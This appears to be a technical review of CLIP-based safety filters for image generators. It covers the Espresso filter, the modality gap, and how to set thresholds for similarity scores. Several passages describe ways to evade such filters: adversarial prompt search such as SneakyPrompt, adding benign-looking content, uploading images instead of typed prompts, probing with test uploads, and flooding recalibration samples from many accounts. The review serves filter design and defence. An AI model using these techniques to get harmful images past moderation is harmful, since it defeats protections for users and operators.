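The test used 1,125 prompts and images from a public contest for finding failures in image generators. Five or six trained raters judged each prompt and each image separately, and a pair counted as amplification if a larger share of raters found the image harmful than found the prompt harmful. For sexual content, the method detected 92% of amplification cases, and 58.5% of the pairs it flagged were actual cases. For violence, it detected 56.6%, and 32.2% of its flags were correct. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same test data.

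Classifiers trained to recognise harm did better than CLIP. The best method based on them detected 95% of the sexual cases, and 91% of its flags were correct. It detected 55.4% of the violent cases, about as many as CLIP did, but 70.8% of its flags were correct. So CLIP's main weakness was false alarms. Hao and colleagues recommend their CLIP method only to people who lack such classifiers.

The modality gap also puts the two values in the subtraction on different scales, because H(image) compares an image with words while H(prompt) compares text with text. The threshold has to correct for this difference.

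As a filter, the method would also have a large gap, because it may miss harmful images that the prompt openly requests. A prompt for a violent picture already has a high harm level, so the picture may not exceed it by much. The method is better suited to measuring how often a generator produces harmful images that nobody requested. In this study, for instance, the raters' judgments showed that images of women were significantly more likely than images of men to be more sexual than their prompts.

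### Espresso: adding acceptable concepts

The Stable Diffusion filter measures only how close an image is to forbidden concepts, so moving the image's embedding away from them in any direction can help evade the filter. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that pairs each unacceptable concept with an acceptable one, such as "violence" with "peaceful" and "nudity" with "clean". For copyrighted characters, the acceptable concept is a broader category, such as "robot" for R2-D2. The filter blocks an image if it is closer to the unacceptable concept than to the acceptable one.

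To express this as a share between 0 and 1, Espresso uses the same formula and temperature as CLIP's training. With u for the image's similarity to the unacceptable concept and a for its similarity to the acceptable one, the unacceptable share is

g = exp(100u)/(exp(100u) + exp(100a))

If u is 0.22 and a is 0.20, then g is 0.88 and the filter blocks the image. Like CLIP's training loss, g depends only on the difference between similarities, so it fits what CLIP learned better than a fixed threshold does.

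The change also affects dilution. In the idealised calculation, parts of a picture that are unrelated to both concepts divide both similarities by √n, which shrinks the margin but doesn't reverse the decision. To reverse it, an adversary would have to add things that resemble the acceptable concept, which may not be hard when that concept is as broad as "peaceful".

The rule splits the whole sphere into two halves, so it classifies even images that have nothing to do with violence or peace. For these images, a small difference in similarity to the two concepts decides the result. The choice of acceptable concept therefore matters. Das and colleagues rejected "clothed" as the counterpart of "nudity" because using it blocked acceptable pictures that showed a little skin.

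They also fine-tuned CLIP to push unacceptable and acceptable concepts further apart, using ten unacceptable prompts, ten acceptable ones and an image for each. On images from an attack, "nudity" outscored its acceptable counterpart by an average of 10.3 on their scale before fine-tuning and 16.8 after. For celebrities, the margin barely grew, for example from 4.79 to 4.87.

### Espresso's results and its robustness claim

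Das and colleagues compared Espresso with an older filter, Unsafe Diffusion, a small neural network trained on CLIP embeddings. They left out the original Stable Diffusion filter because Unsafe Diffusion had already outperformed it. The unacceptable test images came from prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, so some images counted as misses may have been harmless. The harmless images came from 200 captions of everyday photos.

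| | Missed by Unsafe Diffusion | Missed by Espresso | Harmless images blocked by Espresso | Missed by Espresso under the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39% | 14% | 1% | 40% |
| Violence | 90% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Disturbing | 89% | 53% | 1% | 70% |
| Hateful | 100% | 42% | 6% | 37% |

Espresso missed fewer unsafe images than Unsafe Diffusion in every category, though it still let through about half of the disturbing ones. It also blocked more harmless images in the violence and hate categories than Unsafe Diffusion, which blocked 1% in each category.

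The violence filter may block much more than 8% of harmless images. In an appendix, Das and colleagues report that the same settings blocked 50% of harmless images in their validation data, which also came from captions of everyday photos. The violence filter also scored low on a separate measure of how well the final images match ordinary prompts, at 0.59 compared with 0.94 for the nudity filter. Das and colleagues do not explain how these figures fit with the 8%. They also do not test borderline images, such as a film poster with a sword on it, where a filter is most likely to be wrong.

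The researchers assumed an attacker who has a full copy of the generator and the filter to practise on but can send only text prompts to the real system. They tried five published methods of finding prompts that produce forbidden images, most of them adapted to account for the filter. Across the five attacks and four categories, Espresso missed fewer images than Unsafe Diffusion in 18 of 20 comparisons and tied in the other two.

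Some of these attacks were weak tests. Espresso missed 53% of disturbing images with no attack but only 2% under one of the attacks, which may have produced more blatant images. SneakyPrompt, a search method designed to get past filters, was the most effective attack for nudity and disturbing content. It raised the miss rate for nudity from 14% to 40%.

Das and colleagues also prove a guarantee about changes to the embedding itself. Let m be the amount by which g exceeds the cut-off for blocking an image. No change smaller than the following fraction of the embedding's length can then reverse the decision:

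2m/(100 + 2m)

With a cut-off of 0.5, m is at most 0.5, because g cannot exceed 1. The guarantee therefore covers changes of at most 1/101 (just under 1%) of the embedding's length, even in the clearest cases. On real images, whose embeddings had an average length of 17, the guaranteed distance was below 0.15.

The researchers call this bound loose, and elementary geometry supports this. With a cut-off of 0.5, the boundary is a flat plane through the centre of the sphere. The image embedding's distance from this plane, as a fraction of the embedding's length, is exactly (u − a)/d, where d is the distance between the two concepts' embeddings, each scaled to length 1. If the image's similarities to the two concepts differ by 0.05 and the concepts have a similarity of 0.8, d is 0.63 and the distance to the boundary is about 8% of the embedding's length, roughly eight times what the guarantee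 covers.

Whether even 8% is enough depends on what an adversary can control. Das and colleagues argue that someone who can only write prompts cannot place an embedding exactly where they want it. In a small trial, they altered images so that Espresso passed them, then searched for prompts that would recreate them. The images generated from those prompts looked very different and did not evade the filter. But the argument doesn't hold on a service where people upload their own pictures, because they can alter the image directly. The evaluation also covered only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one forbidden concept at a time, so Espresso's performance with a full list of concepts remains untested.

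## Choosing text or image reference points: the modality gap

The Stable Diffusion filter and Espresso both compare images with stored texts. A builder could store example images instead, or store both together. The choice matters because of the modality gap, the separation between images and texts in CLIP's space. A photo of a knife is usually closer to a photo of a beach than to the words "a photo of a knife", so the same similarity score means something different for an image and a text than for two images.

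### How far apart images and texts lie

Liang, Zhang and colleagues first described the gap in 2022, in *Mind the Gap*. They embedded 5,000 photos and their captions with CLIP and found a distance of 0.82, out of a possible 2, between the average photo embedding and the average caption embedding. Models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences had gaps too.

Embeddings of the same kind also crowd together in what the researchers call a cone. Two CLIP image embeddings had an average similarity of 0.47, and two text embeddings 0.51, whatever their content. These figures also give a rough value for s, the average similarity of an image and a text. The squared distance between the two averages is the image–image average plus the text–text average, minus 2s:

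0.82² ≈ 0.47 + 0.51 − 2s

This gives s ≈ 0.15, if all the figures describe the same version of CLIP. Two arbitrary photos therefore score about three times as high as an arbitrary photo and sentence. The Stable Diffusion filter's thresholds, 0.18 to 0.22, are only slightly above the score for an unrelated photo and sentence.

The gap between image and text embeddings is close to a fixed offset. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) examined 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, using both CLIP and SigLIP. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and an embedding's position along that direction was enough to tell images from texts without error. However, images and texts were still distinguishable in 21 of the 23 combinations after the researchers subtracted each modality's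 average. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) likewise reports that the difference in averages explains most, but not all, of the mismatch between images and texts.

### Why the gap exists

If the offset is the same for all content, a builder can measure it once and subtract it. If it varies, subtracting an average moves some concepts too far and others not far enough. Theories about what causes the gap can help us judge which case is more likely.

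Liang and colleagues trace the gap partly to the encoders' state before training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs, even random noise, into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, the average similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. The cones come largely from the nonlinear steps between layers, since networks without these steps showed little of the effect. One network, given the same data but started from 25 different sets of random weights, produced 25 different cones. CLIP's two encoders also start from different random weights, so image and text embeddings are in different cones when training begins.

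To find out why training doesn't close the gap between image and text embeddings, the researchers moved a trained CLIP model's embeddings towards each other and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 1/100, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. They also trained two CLIP models from scratch. One began with a gap of 1.19 and ended with 1.30. For the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, and its gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. So the starting position explains part of the gap, but training can also create a large gap where there was almost none.

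Later work attributed more of the gap to the contrastive loss. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, used identical images as pairs and removed any gap before training. After training, a linear classifier identified which encoder had produced each embedding with perfect accuracy. But the distance between the two encoders' average embeddings was only 0.06, so the experiment shows that the loss can separate the embeddings but doesn't explain a gap as large as CLIP's.

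Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, got a much larger gap. They gave two image encoders the same starting weights and trained them on pairs of distorted copies of handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01 the encoders ended up 0.75 apart, but at 0.09 the distance was only 0.07. Their explanation is that real encoders always rank some wrong matches above the right one. At a low temperature τ, the loss for such an error is roughly

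(highest similarity − correct similarity)/τ

An encoder that can't correct the ranking can still lower this loss by making the similarities more equal. It does this by packing its embeddings into a tight cluster away from the other encoder's.

Another proposed cause is unequal information, since an image contains far more than its caption mentions. This can't be necessary for a gap, because Fahim's and Mager's teams got gaps with the same kind of image on both sides. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, try to rule it out with a case in which two images share one caption. They argue that the loss is lowest only when all three points coincide, but their formula doesn't support this. The two captions are identical, so each always gets half of an image's share. Each image also gets half of the caption's share whenever the two images are equally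 far from it. The loss is then the same at any distance, so in this case it favors neither opening nor closing a gap.

### Two theorems about how the gap persists

Chowers and colleagues also give the most detailed account of how a gap survives training. For each image, the contrastive loss divides a total share of 1 among all the texts, giving more to closer texts. Let S be the sum of one text's shares across all the images. S averages 1 across the texts. In the next training step, a text moves away from the images if its S is above 1 and towards them if it is below 1.

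Suppose that images and texts start as two tight clusters, far apart, and that three texts have S values of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The text with 1.2 is nearest to the images, so it moves away from them, while the text with 0.8 is farthest and moves toward them. The first theorem shows that, in general, early training shrinks each cluster's spread along the gap until the cluster is nearly flat in that direction.

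The second theorem describes what happens afterwards. Let every image have the coordinate a along the gap and every text the coordinate b. A text feels a pull towards its own image and a push away from all the images together, and along the gap these add up to

(a − b) − ((1 + S)/2)(a − b)

If S is 1, the result is 0 and the text doesn't move along the gap. The same holds for the images. Training continues to align matching pairs in every other direction, and it ends with the same offset between every image and its text, perpendicular to the spread of both clusters.

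The first theorem assumes tight, distant clusters, which the researchers found in untrained versions of CLIP. The second assumes that S equals 1 for every item from some point onwards. In their simulations, this was roughly true late in training but not at the start. The theorems therefore don't prove that training leads from the first stage to the second, although the simulated points did move from one to the other.

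Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, instead attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which an encoder uses only some of the available dimensions. They prove that, with unlimited training pairs, the lowest-loss arrangement has no gap, even if images and texts have to stay in cones. But if the images lie in one flat slice through the centre of the space and the texts in another, a gap remains, equal to the smallest possible angle between the slices. CLIP's embeddings do collapse in this way. However, in simulations by Chowers and colleagues, points spread equally in all directions still ended with a gap, and fully collapsed points ended without one.

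These theories partly answer different questions. Yi and colleagues describe the lowest possible loss, while Chowers and colleagues' theorems describe where training may stop. Training can stop early because, with or without a gap, the loss is close to zero once every item is clearly nearer to its partner than to the alternatives.

The two theorems also don't fully explain CLIP. In the simulations behind them, clusters that began with no gap never developed one, whereas the networks of Liang's and Mager's teams developed gaps of about 0.75 from almost none. Mager's explanation depends on the errors of a real encoder, which the simulations lack because they move points freely. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) summarises a separate analysis of training that also identifies mismatched pairs and a learnable temperature as key contributors to the gap. The most plausible account is therefore that random weights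 create an offset, the loss does little to remove it, and a low temperature adds to it when some pairs are hard to match. The resulting offset should be nearly constant, as Sharma and Saxena's measurements suggest.

### What the gap does to scores

A simplified example shows the consequences. Give each embedding a weight of 0.4 on its meaning and 0.6 on a modality direction, which depends only on whether it is an image or a text. The weights are shares of the embedding's squared length. The meaning part is perpendicular to both modality directions, and these have a cosine of −0.25 with each other. The similarity of two items is then

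0.4 × cos(their meanings) + 0.6 × cos(their modality directions)

| Comparison | Same meaning | Unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Image with text | 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Image with image, or text with text | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 | 0.6 |

The example exaggerates CLIP's gap, as its two averages would be 1.22 apart, compared with 0.82 in CLIP. But in CLIP, too, unrelated images score higher than a matching image and text.

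The modality gap doesn't change rankings within one kind of comparison. It lowers every image–text score by 0.15, so the best matching text still scores highest. This is why CLIP can classify photos well despite the gap.

A single threshold does not work for both image–text pairs and pairs of the same modality. A threshold of 0.05 separates matching from unrelated image–text pairs, but it would flag every image that the filter compares with a stored image. A threshold of 0.8 would work for pairs of images but would never flag an image for matching a text. Suppose a service checks both prompts and pictures against stored texts, using one threshold set for prompts. Any user, even one who knows nothing about the filter, could then evade it by sending a picture instead of a typed request that would have been caught.

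Mixing images and texts in one bank fails too. Suppose the bank contains the text "a stabbing" and a photo of a garden, and someone uploads a photo of a stabbing. Its similarity is 0.25 to the text and 0.6 to the garden photo, so its nearest neighbour is the harmless photo. Texts in such a bank barely affect the results for images.

A constant offset does less damage to a method that subtracts scores, such as Hao and colleagues' measure of harm amplification. In the example, the scores of an image and a prompt with the same meaning always differ by −0.75, whether or not they match the list of harmful words.

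*Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse search gets when a collection mixes text and images. The researchers ran text queries on document collections in which they had replaced some documents with screenshots of the same text. They scored the top ten results with NDCG@10, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. The score was 0.22 when all the documents were text and 0.36 when all were screenshots, but it fell to 0.02 when 99% were screenshots. The few remaining texts filled the top places whether they were relevant or not. When the researchers simulated a search engine that always ranks screenshots last, they got almost the same curve, which supports their view that the modality gap was responsible.

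Sharma and Saxena set a harder test, in which the right answer to a text query was always an image, and vice versa. The average score across 48 setups was 0.0002. Removing the single main direction of the gap raised it to 0.2160, while removing a random direction had no effect.

### Texts, images or two separate sets

Text reference points are the easiest to create because an operator can write down a policy in words, without collecting or storing harmful pictures. They also rely on the comparison that CLIP's training optimises, between an image and a text. But the results depend on the wording. In an example from Chowers and colleagues, CLIP labels a photo of a dog correctly when the options begin "a photo of a", but labels it as a frog when they begin "photograph of the". Such changes to the wording around the class names can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%.

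Rewording a filter's stored concepts may affect whether their scores cross a threshold more than it affects how they rank. The researchers found that rewording shifts text embeddings partly in a common direction. A shift shared by all the stored concepts would leave their order unchanged for a given image, but it would raise or lower every score relative to a fixed threshold. The builder should therefore reset the thresholds after any rewording. Averaging the embeddings of several phrasings, as Fahim and colleagues do when they classify photos, makes a stored concept less dependent on any one phrase.

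Image reference points avoid the gap because both sides of the comparison are images. They may also preserve the links between objects and attributes that an image–text comparison loses. The objection is that CLIP's loss doesn't directly control the distances between images. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) report that many researchers consider CLIP poorly suited to comparing images with each other, and they re-examine the evidence for that view. Sharma and Saxena treat the question as contested. A builder should therefore test an image bank on labelled images before relying on it.

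The safest way to combine texts and images is to keep them in two separate sets. The filter compares an upload with the stored texts and the stored images, and flags it if either score exceeds the threshold for that set. In the example, the thresholds could be 0.05 for texts and 0.8 for images. Texts can then cover subjects the operator has no pictures of, and images can cover material that is hard to describe. However, the operator has to set two thresholds, and each comparison can produce a false alarm.

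The modality gap also affects reference points made by averaging an image and its caption. Li and colleagues found that these averages often performed worse in search than the image or the text alone.

### Closing the gap

The simplest correction is to subtract the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding, then rescale the results to length 1. In the worked example, this removes the modality directions completely, so two items with the same meaning score 1 and two unrelated items score 0, whether they are images, texts or one of each.

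Real embeddings improve less than that, but search over mixed text and images still improves clearly. Li and colleagues raised NDCG@10 by up to 26 percentage points on their benchmark. Sharma and Saxena raised the score from 0.4543 to 0.6892 on a version of the same benchmark.

The effect on other tasks depends on the correction. Sharma and Saxena compared four, using the same main direction for the first three:

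| Change to the embeddings | Accuracy in classifying photos | Search between images and texts (mean recall, 0 to 1) | Search in a mixed collection (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed amount along the direction | −2.06 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the direction | −2.13 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it, then rescale to length 1 | −9.14 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract the full averages | +2.47 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

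Accuracy can change only slightly even when many individual decisions change. Subtracting the fixed amount changed 27% of classifications: 7.8% of photos went from right to wrong, 5.8% went from wrong to right, and the other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. An operator who corrects the gap in a working filter should expect a similar number of changes and check which images they affect.

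Reducing the gap can lower accuracy because the real gap isn't exactly perpendicular to the text embeddings. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) analyze a correction that moves images and texts towards each other by a fraction α of the gap vector g. Before rescaling, the score of a class with text embedding t changes by −α(g · t), plus terms that are the same for every class. If, for example, g · t is −0.38 for "knife" and −0.34 for "gun", and α is 0.5, the first term adds 0.19 and 0.17 to their scores, so "knife" gains 0.02 over "gun" for every image. That gain is half the difference between the lowest and highest thresholds in the Stable Diffusion filter.

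As Sato and colleagues narrowed the gap on ten sets of photos, accuracy rose at first, then fell as predictions became concentrated in a few classes. The classes the formula favoured tended to receive too many predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. In a filter with a list of forbidden concepts, the same effect would make some concepts match too often and others too rarely, so each concept would need a new threshold.

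The size of the gap is also a poor measure of an encoder's quality. In the 60 models that Char and colleagues trained, the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but accuracy did not follow the same pattern. Liang and colleagues got slightly better results on one set of photos by widening the gap (90.8%, up from 90.1%) and on a set of satellite images by narrowing it (56.5%, up from 54.1%).

Developers can also train a model to have a smaller gap. Mager and colleagues changed the loss so that some of the wrong matches in a batch come from the same modality, which removes the advantage of keeping images and texts apart. When they fine-tuned CLIP with a small share of such matches, the gap was 0.12 instead of 0.88. Search results were almost unchanged, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, was 54.0% instead of 51.9%. Raising the temperature to 0.70 reduced the gap to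 0.02 but also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 15.5%.

Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, replaced embeddings on a sphere with embeddings whose entries are never negative and add up to 1. They report that the distance between the average image and text embeddings fell by 97% to 99%, partly because all distances are smaller in the new space. In one test, with a small added network and a set of captioned photos, the distance fell from 0.411 to 0.012, but relative to the spread of the embeddings it fell only from 0.438 to 0.239. Text-to-image search quality hardly changed, at 0.686 compared with 0.688.

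### Stability when embeddings or captions change

The evidence for closing the gap is more consistent when the aim is stability. Chowers and colleagues prove that, if the gap is perpendicular to the texts, removing it makes decisions less sensitive to random noise in the text embeddings. Noise tilts the plane that forms the boundary between two captions, and the tilt shifts the boundary more for images that are farther from the captions.

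Let σ be the size of the noise in each entry of a caption's embedding, and r the image's distance from the midpoint of the two captions. The typical error in the comparison is then √2 · σ · r. If closing the gap reduces r from 1.0 to 0.6, the error falls by 40%. The image's margin over the boundary stays the same, so the noise changes fewer decisions.

In practice, the researchers shift the text embeddings only along the part of the gap that is perpendicular to the directions in which those embeddings vary most. On ImageNet and a set of captioned photos, this lowered accuracy by less than 1% and increased the share of decisions that survived noise by up to about 10%. The shift also helped when they stored embeddings at lower precision, as an operator with a large bank might do to save space.

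One experiment tested rewording with multiple-choice questions about photos, replacing the correct answer with another acceptable one and the wrong answers with random ones. Closing the gap raised accuracy on these altered questions but did not change accuracy on the originals. The theorem does not cover this result because it assumes noise that is unrelated across entries, and rewording shifts many entries together. Neither the theorem nor the experiments address perturbations that an attacker chooses in order to change the decision.

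### Tests on harmful material

Nobody appears to have tested whether correcting the modality gap makes a harm detector more accurate. Studies of such corrections mostly use everyday photos and captions. The closest evidence comes from two small tests by Liang and colleagues.

In one test, CLIP was used to recognise hateful memes. Widening the modality gap gave the best result, but accuracy rose only from 58.00% to 58.11%, which is too little to matter.

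In the other test, Liang and colleagues checked CLIP for harmful mistakes by having it label 10,954 photos of faces. The possible labels included animals and terms such as "thief" and "criminal". When they widened the gap from 0.82 to 0.97, CLIP chose an offensive label less often for all seven racial groups. The rate fell from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces and from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces. Making the gap too small increased the crime-related labels. If a filter stores concepts related to crime, narrowing the gap to improve its search results could therefore make it wrongly flag more pictures of ordinary people.

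It is also unclear whether an offset measured on ordinary photos is right for harmful ones. Sharma and Saxena found that the main direction of the gap was stable in 62 of 63 comparisons between datasets, but the datasets contained material such as captioned photos, satellite images and house numbers. A builder can check this by measuring the average offset separately on harmful and harmless image–caption pairs. If the two offsets differ, subtracting a single average will shift the scores of harmful and harmless images by different amounts.

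## Setting the threshold when similarity scores are unevenly scaled

A threshold works best when the same score means the same thing for every input and every concept. In CLIP's space it doesn't, even when all the embeddings come from one modality. Pairs of unrelated photos have an average similarity of about 0.47, whereas directions spread evenly over a sphere would average 0. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine similarity of random pairs. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports averages for seven text models, ranging from 0.059 for word2vec, an early word-embedding model, to 0.997 for GPT-2, where a similarity of 0.95 would be unusually low.

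### How a shared direction raises every score

Write each embedding as m + r, where m is the average embedding and r is whatever distinguishes the item from the average. Suppose that two items are unrelated, so that their r parts are at right angles to each other and to m. Their dot product is then ‖m‖². If both r parts have the same length, the similarity is

cos = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖r‖²)

When m and r are equally long, two items with nothing particular in common have a similarity of 0.5.

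Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured these lengths on a standard set of captioned photos, using embeddings not yet rescaled to length 1. The average embedding was 0.94 times as long as a typical r for images and 1.03 times as long for texts. With these ratios, the formula gives similarities of 0.47 and 0.51, the same averages Liang and colleagues measured directly. So the shared mean explains nearly all of CLIP's high baseline.

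### Two off-centre shells

The "double ellipsoid" consists of one shell for images and one for texts. They are shells because nearly every item lies at about the same distance from its modality's average. For photos this distance averaged 7.59, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and no photo lay near the average. The shells are not centred on the origin because a few of the 512 dimensions have averages far from zero. Two of the dimensions were enough to distinguish every image in the collection from every text.

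The shells also aren't round, because some dimensions vary much more than others and many vary together. A dimension with three times the usual spread contributes nine times as much to the squared distance from the mean. If the difference between a toy gun and a real one lies mostly in dimensions with little spread, it will barely change the cosine similarity.

CLIP's training seems to favour off-centre embeddings. When Levi and Gilboa shifted the image embeddings towards the origin, the loss fell for pairs that CLIP matched correctly but rose for pairs it got wrong. The total loss was lowest near the original position.

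### Common and rare content

Levi and Gilboa base their explanation on captions that fit more than one image. A training batch may contain several street scenes, and the loss treats each one's caption as wrong for all the others. The encoder can lower the resulting loss by placing common scenes near the mean, where their similarities differ less. Captions of rare subjects fit fewer other images, so rare subjects can lie farther from the mean.

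Conformity is meant to measure how common an item is, and is defined as the item's average similarity to all the other items. It had a correlation of 0.9998 with similarity to the mean embedding, so one comparison can replace thousands. This correlation follows from algebra, because the average of an embedding's dot products with many others is its dot product with their average. It therefore can't show that subjects people often photograph lie near the mean.

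The researchers' examples do suggest this. High-conformity photos showed scenes that could be anywhere, while low-conformity ones showed distinctive people or objects. Yu and colleagues provide a more independent test, because they sorted captions by how often the concepts in them occur. A measure based on distance from the mean placed a randomly chosen caption with rare concepts farther out than one with common concepts 78% of the time.

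Images also differ in how well they match texts in general. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024) compared small photos of animals and vehicles with 1,850 labels, nearly all irrelevant to any given photo. They also built a detector that accepts images similar to a few normal labels and rejects the rest. It wrongly accepted more of the images that scored high with all labels, and wrongly rejected more of those that scored low with all labels. A filter that rejects images similar to forbidden concepts would make the opposite errors, flagging harmless images that score high with all texts and passing harmful images that score low with all texts.

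### The objection that cosine similarity is arbitrary

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argue that for some models the cosine similarity of two items has no definite value. They study linear recommender systems, such as one that learns an embedding for each user and each film so that their dot product predicts whether the user will watch the film. Training constrains these dot products but may not determine the cosine similarities.

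If a user has the embedding (1, 0.5) and two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predictions are 1.5 and 0.5, and the films have a cosine similarity of 0. If we then halve the first entry of the user's embedding and double the second, and do the reverse for the films, the user's embedding becomes (0.5, 1) and the films' embeddings become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The predictions are still 1.5 and 0.5, but the films' cosine similarity is now 0.88.

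In general, if A and B are the tables of embeddings and D is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors, then

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ABᵀ

The penalty that developers add to discourage large values determines whether training selects one particular D. A penalty on the product ABᵀ is the same for every D, so training can end with any of them. One choice of D gives every pair of different items in the full-sized model zero similarity. Separate penalties on the two tables leave a single solution, apart from rotations that don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues don't claim that this solution gives the most meaningful similarities. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, reasonable choices of D produced very different patterns of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar problems, but their proofs cover only linear models.

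*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts this result for models trained on dot products but argues that it doesn't apply to CLIP. CLIP's training rescales every embedding to length 1 before computing the loss, so stretching some dimensions and shrinking others would generally change the similarities and the loss. Rescaling only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already affected the angles. The paper's proof overlooks special cases. If the two films in the example are scaled to length 1, stretching and shrinking their dimensions can raise their similarity from 0 to 0.5 while both lengths stay at 1. A large and varied set of embeddings rules out such cases, so the conclusion should hold for CLIP.

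The reply therefore removes one kind of arbitrariness from CLIP's image–text scores, but it doesn't make them suitable for a fixed threshold. In *UniCLIP*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered letting a model learn its own threshold by subtracting an adjustable number from every similarity. Training can't do this, because shifting every score equally leaves the contrastive loss unchanged. CLIP's loss also doesn't compare images with each other, so the reply applies less to comparisons with a bank of stored photos.

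### Why broad concepts score lower

Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, describe what a well-trained CLIP score measures. With CLIP's final temperature of 1/100, their equation for an image i and a text t becomes

cos(i, t) = [log(p(i|t)/p(i)) + log Z(t)] / 100

Here p(i) is the image's overall probability, p(i|t) is its probability among images that are paired with the text, and Z(t) is a correction for that text. The score thus measures how strongly an image and a text are associated.

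The equation also suggests why concepts need different thresholds. Suppose a text fits one in ten images, and fits each of those equally well. Each matching image is ten times as probable given the text as it is overall, which adds log(10)/100 = 0.023 to its score. For a text that fits one image in 100,000, the increase is 0.115. With equal corrections, a perfect match would therefore score 0.09 higher for the narrow text than for the broad one.

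Bendou, Pasdeloup and colleagues (2024), in *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification*, found that in wildlife photos, broad groups such as plants had lower similarities to their own images than narrow groups did. A threshold chosen on ImageNet suited some levels of the classification but was far from the best value at others. A filter would face the same problem with entries as different in breadth as "weapon" and "hunting rifle".

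In a perfectly trained model, the corrections would not cause trouble. Uchiyama and colleagues give a matching equation for texts given an image, with a correction Z(i). The two probability ratios are equal by definition, so both equations can hold exactly only if every correction is the same number. The image-by-image bias that Goodge and colleagues found suggests that real CLIP models do not meet this condition.

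### One threshold for two concepts

A worked example shows how much uneven scaling matters. Suppose that harmless images have normally distributed scores for two forbidden concepts, A and B, and that the operator uses one threshold of 0.25 for both:

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of harmless images | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Distance from average to 0.25, in standard deviations | 1.5 | 3 |
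| Harmless images flagged at 0.25 | 6.7% | 0.13% |
| Threshold that would flag 1% | 0.267 | 0.230 |

On a service with a million harmless uploads a day, concept A would cause about 67,000 false alarms and concept B about 1,350.

The shared threshold that gives B its lower rate also misses more harmful images of that type. If harmful images of type B had an average score of 0.24, with the same standard deviation of 0.03, the shared threshold would miss 63% of them, while B's own threshold of 0.230 would miss 37%. Anyone who can upload test images and see which ones pass could discover this weakness without knowing anything about embeddings.

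A better threshold can't separate scores that overlap. In the study that introduced CIDER, a detector for manipulated images, raw similarity did not distinguish attacked images from clean ones, and recalibration would not change that.

It is reasonable to assume that scores are normally distributed near the average. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (2026) reports that features from contrastive training, including those of pretrained models, closely follow a normal distribution. But the threshold is in the tail, where small departures from a normal distribution matter most. If B's scores had slightly more extreme values than a normal curve predicts, its false positive rate could easily be several times 0.13%. The operator should therefore count how many real harmless images exceed the threshold. At a rate of 0.13%, about 7,400 harmless images would produce only about ten false alarms.

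### Separate thresholds

The most direct remedy is to give each concept its own threshold, as the Stable Diffusion filter does, but to set it from measured scores. Equivalently, the operator can subtract the concept's average harmless score from each score and divide by the standard deviation of the harmless scores. A score of 0.25 then becomes 1.5 for A and 3 for B, and one threshold works for both. Goodge and colleagues standardise scores this way, using labelled images of each normal class.

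*VIRO* (2026), a system that finds described objects in pictures, shows the typical trade-off. It uses CLIP to check each candidate object, and common labels such as "person" tend to score higher than others. Replacing a fixed threshold with one adapted to the label raised the rate at which the system correctly reported an absent object from 43.1% to 50.2%, but lowered the share of present objects it found from 74.4% to 71.9%.

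Separate thresholds are reliable only if future harmless images resemble the ones used for calibration. If a new group of users raises the average score for concept A by one standard deviation, to 0.24, its threshold of 0.267 will flag about 9% of harmless images instead of 1%, even though the encoder and the concept haven't changed.

Regularly recalibrating the threshold on recent uploads gives attackers some control over it. Suppose the operator always sets it so that 1% of recent uploads exceed it. People with many accounts could then fill slightly more than 1% of the sample with high-scoring images, and the threshold would rise to the level of those scores. They wouldn't need access to the encoder if they could find images that the filter already flags. Calibrating on a fixed set of reviewed harmless images prevents this attack, but the set goes out of date as uploads change.

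### Centring

Centring is the subtraction of averages, followed by rescaling, that can narrow the modality gap. It also affects the scores of individual concepts. Let x be an image embedding, t a text embedding, m the average image and n the average text. Before the rescaling, the new score is

(x − m) · (t − n) = x·t − m·t − x·n + m·n

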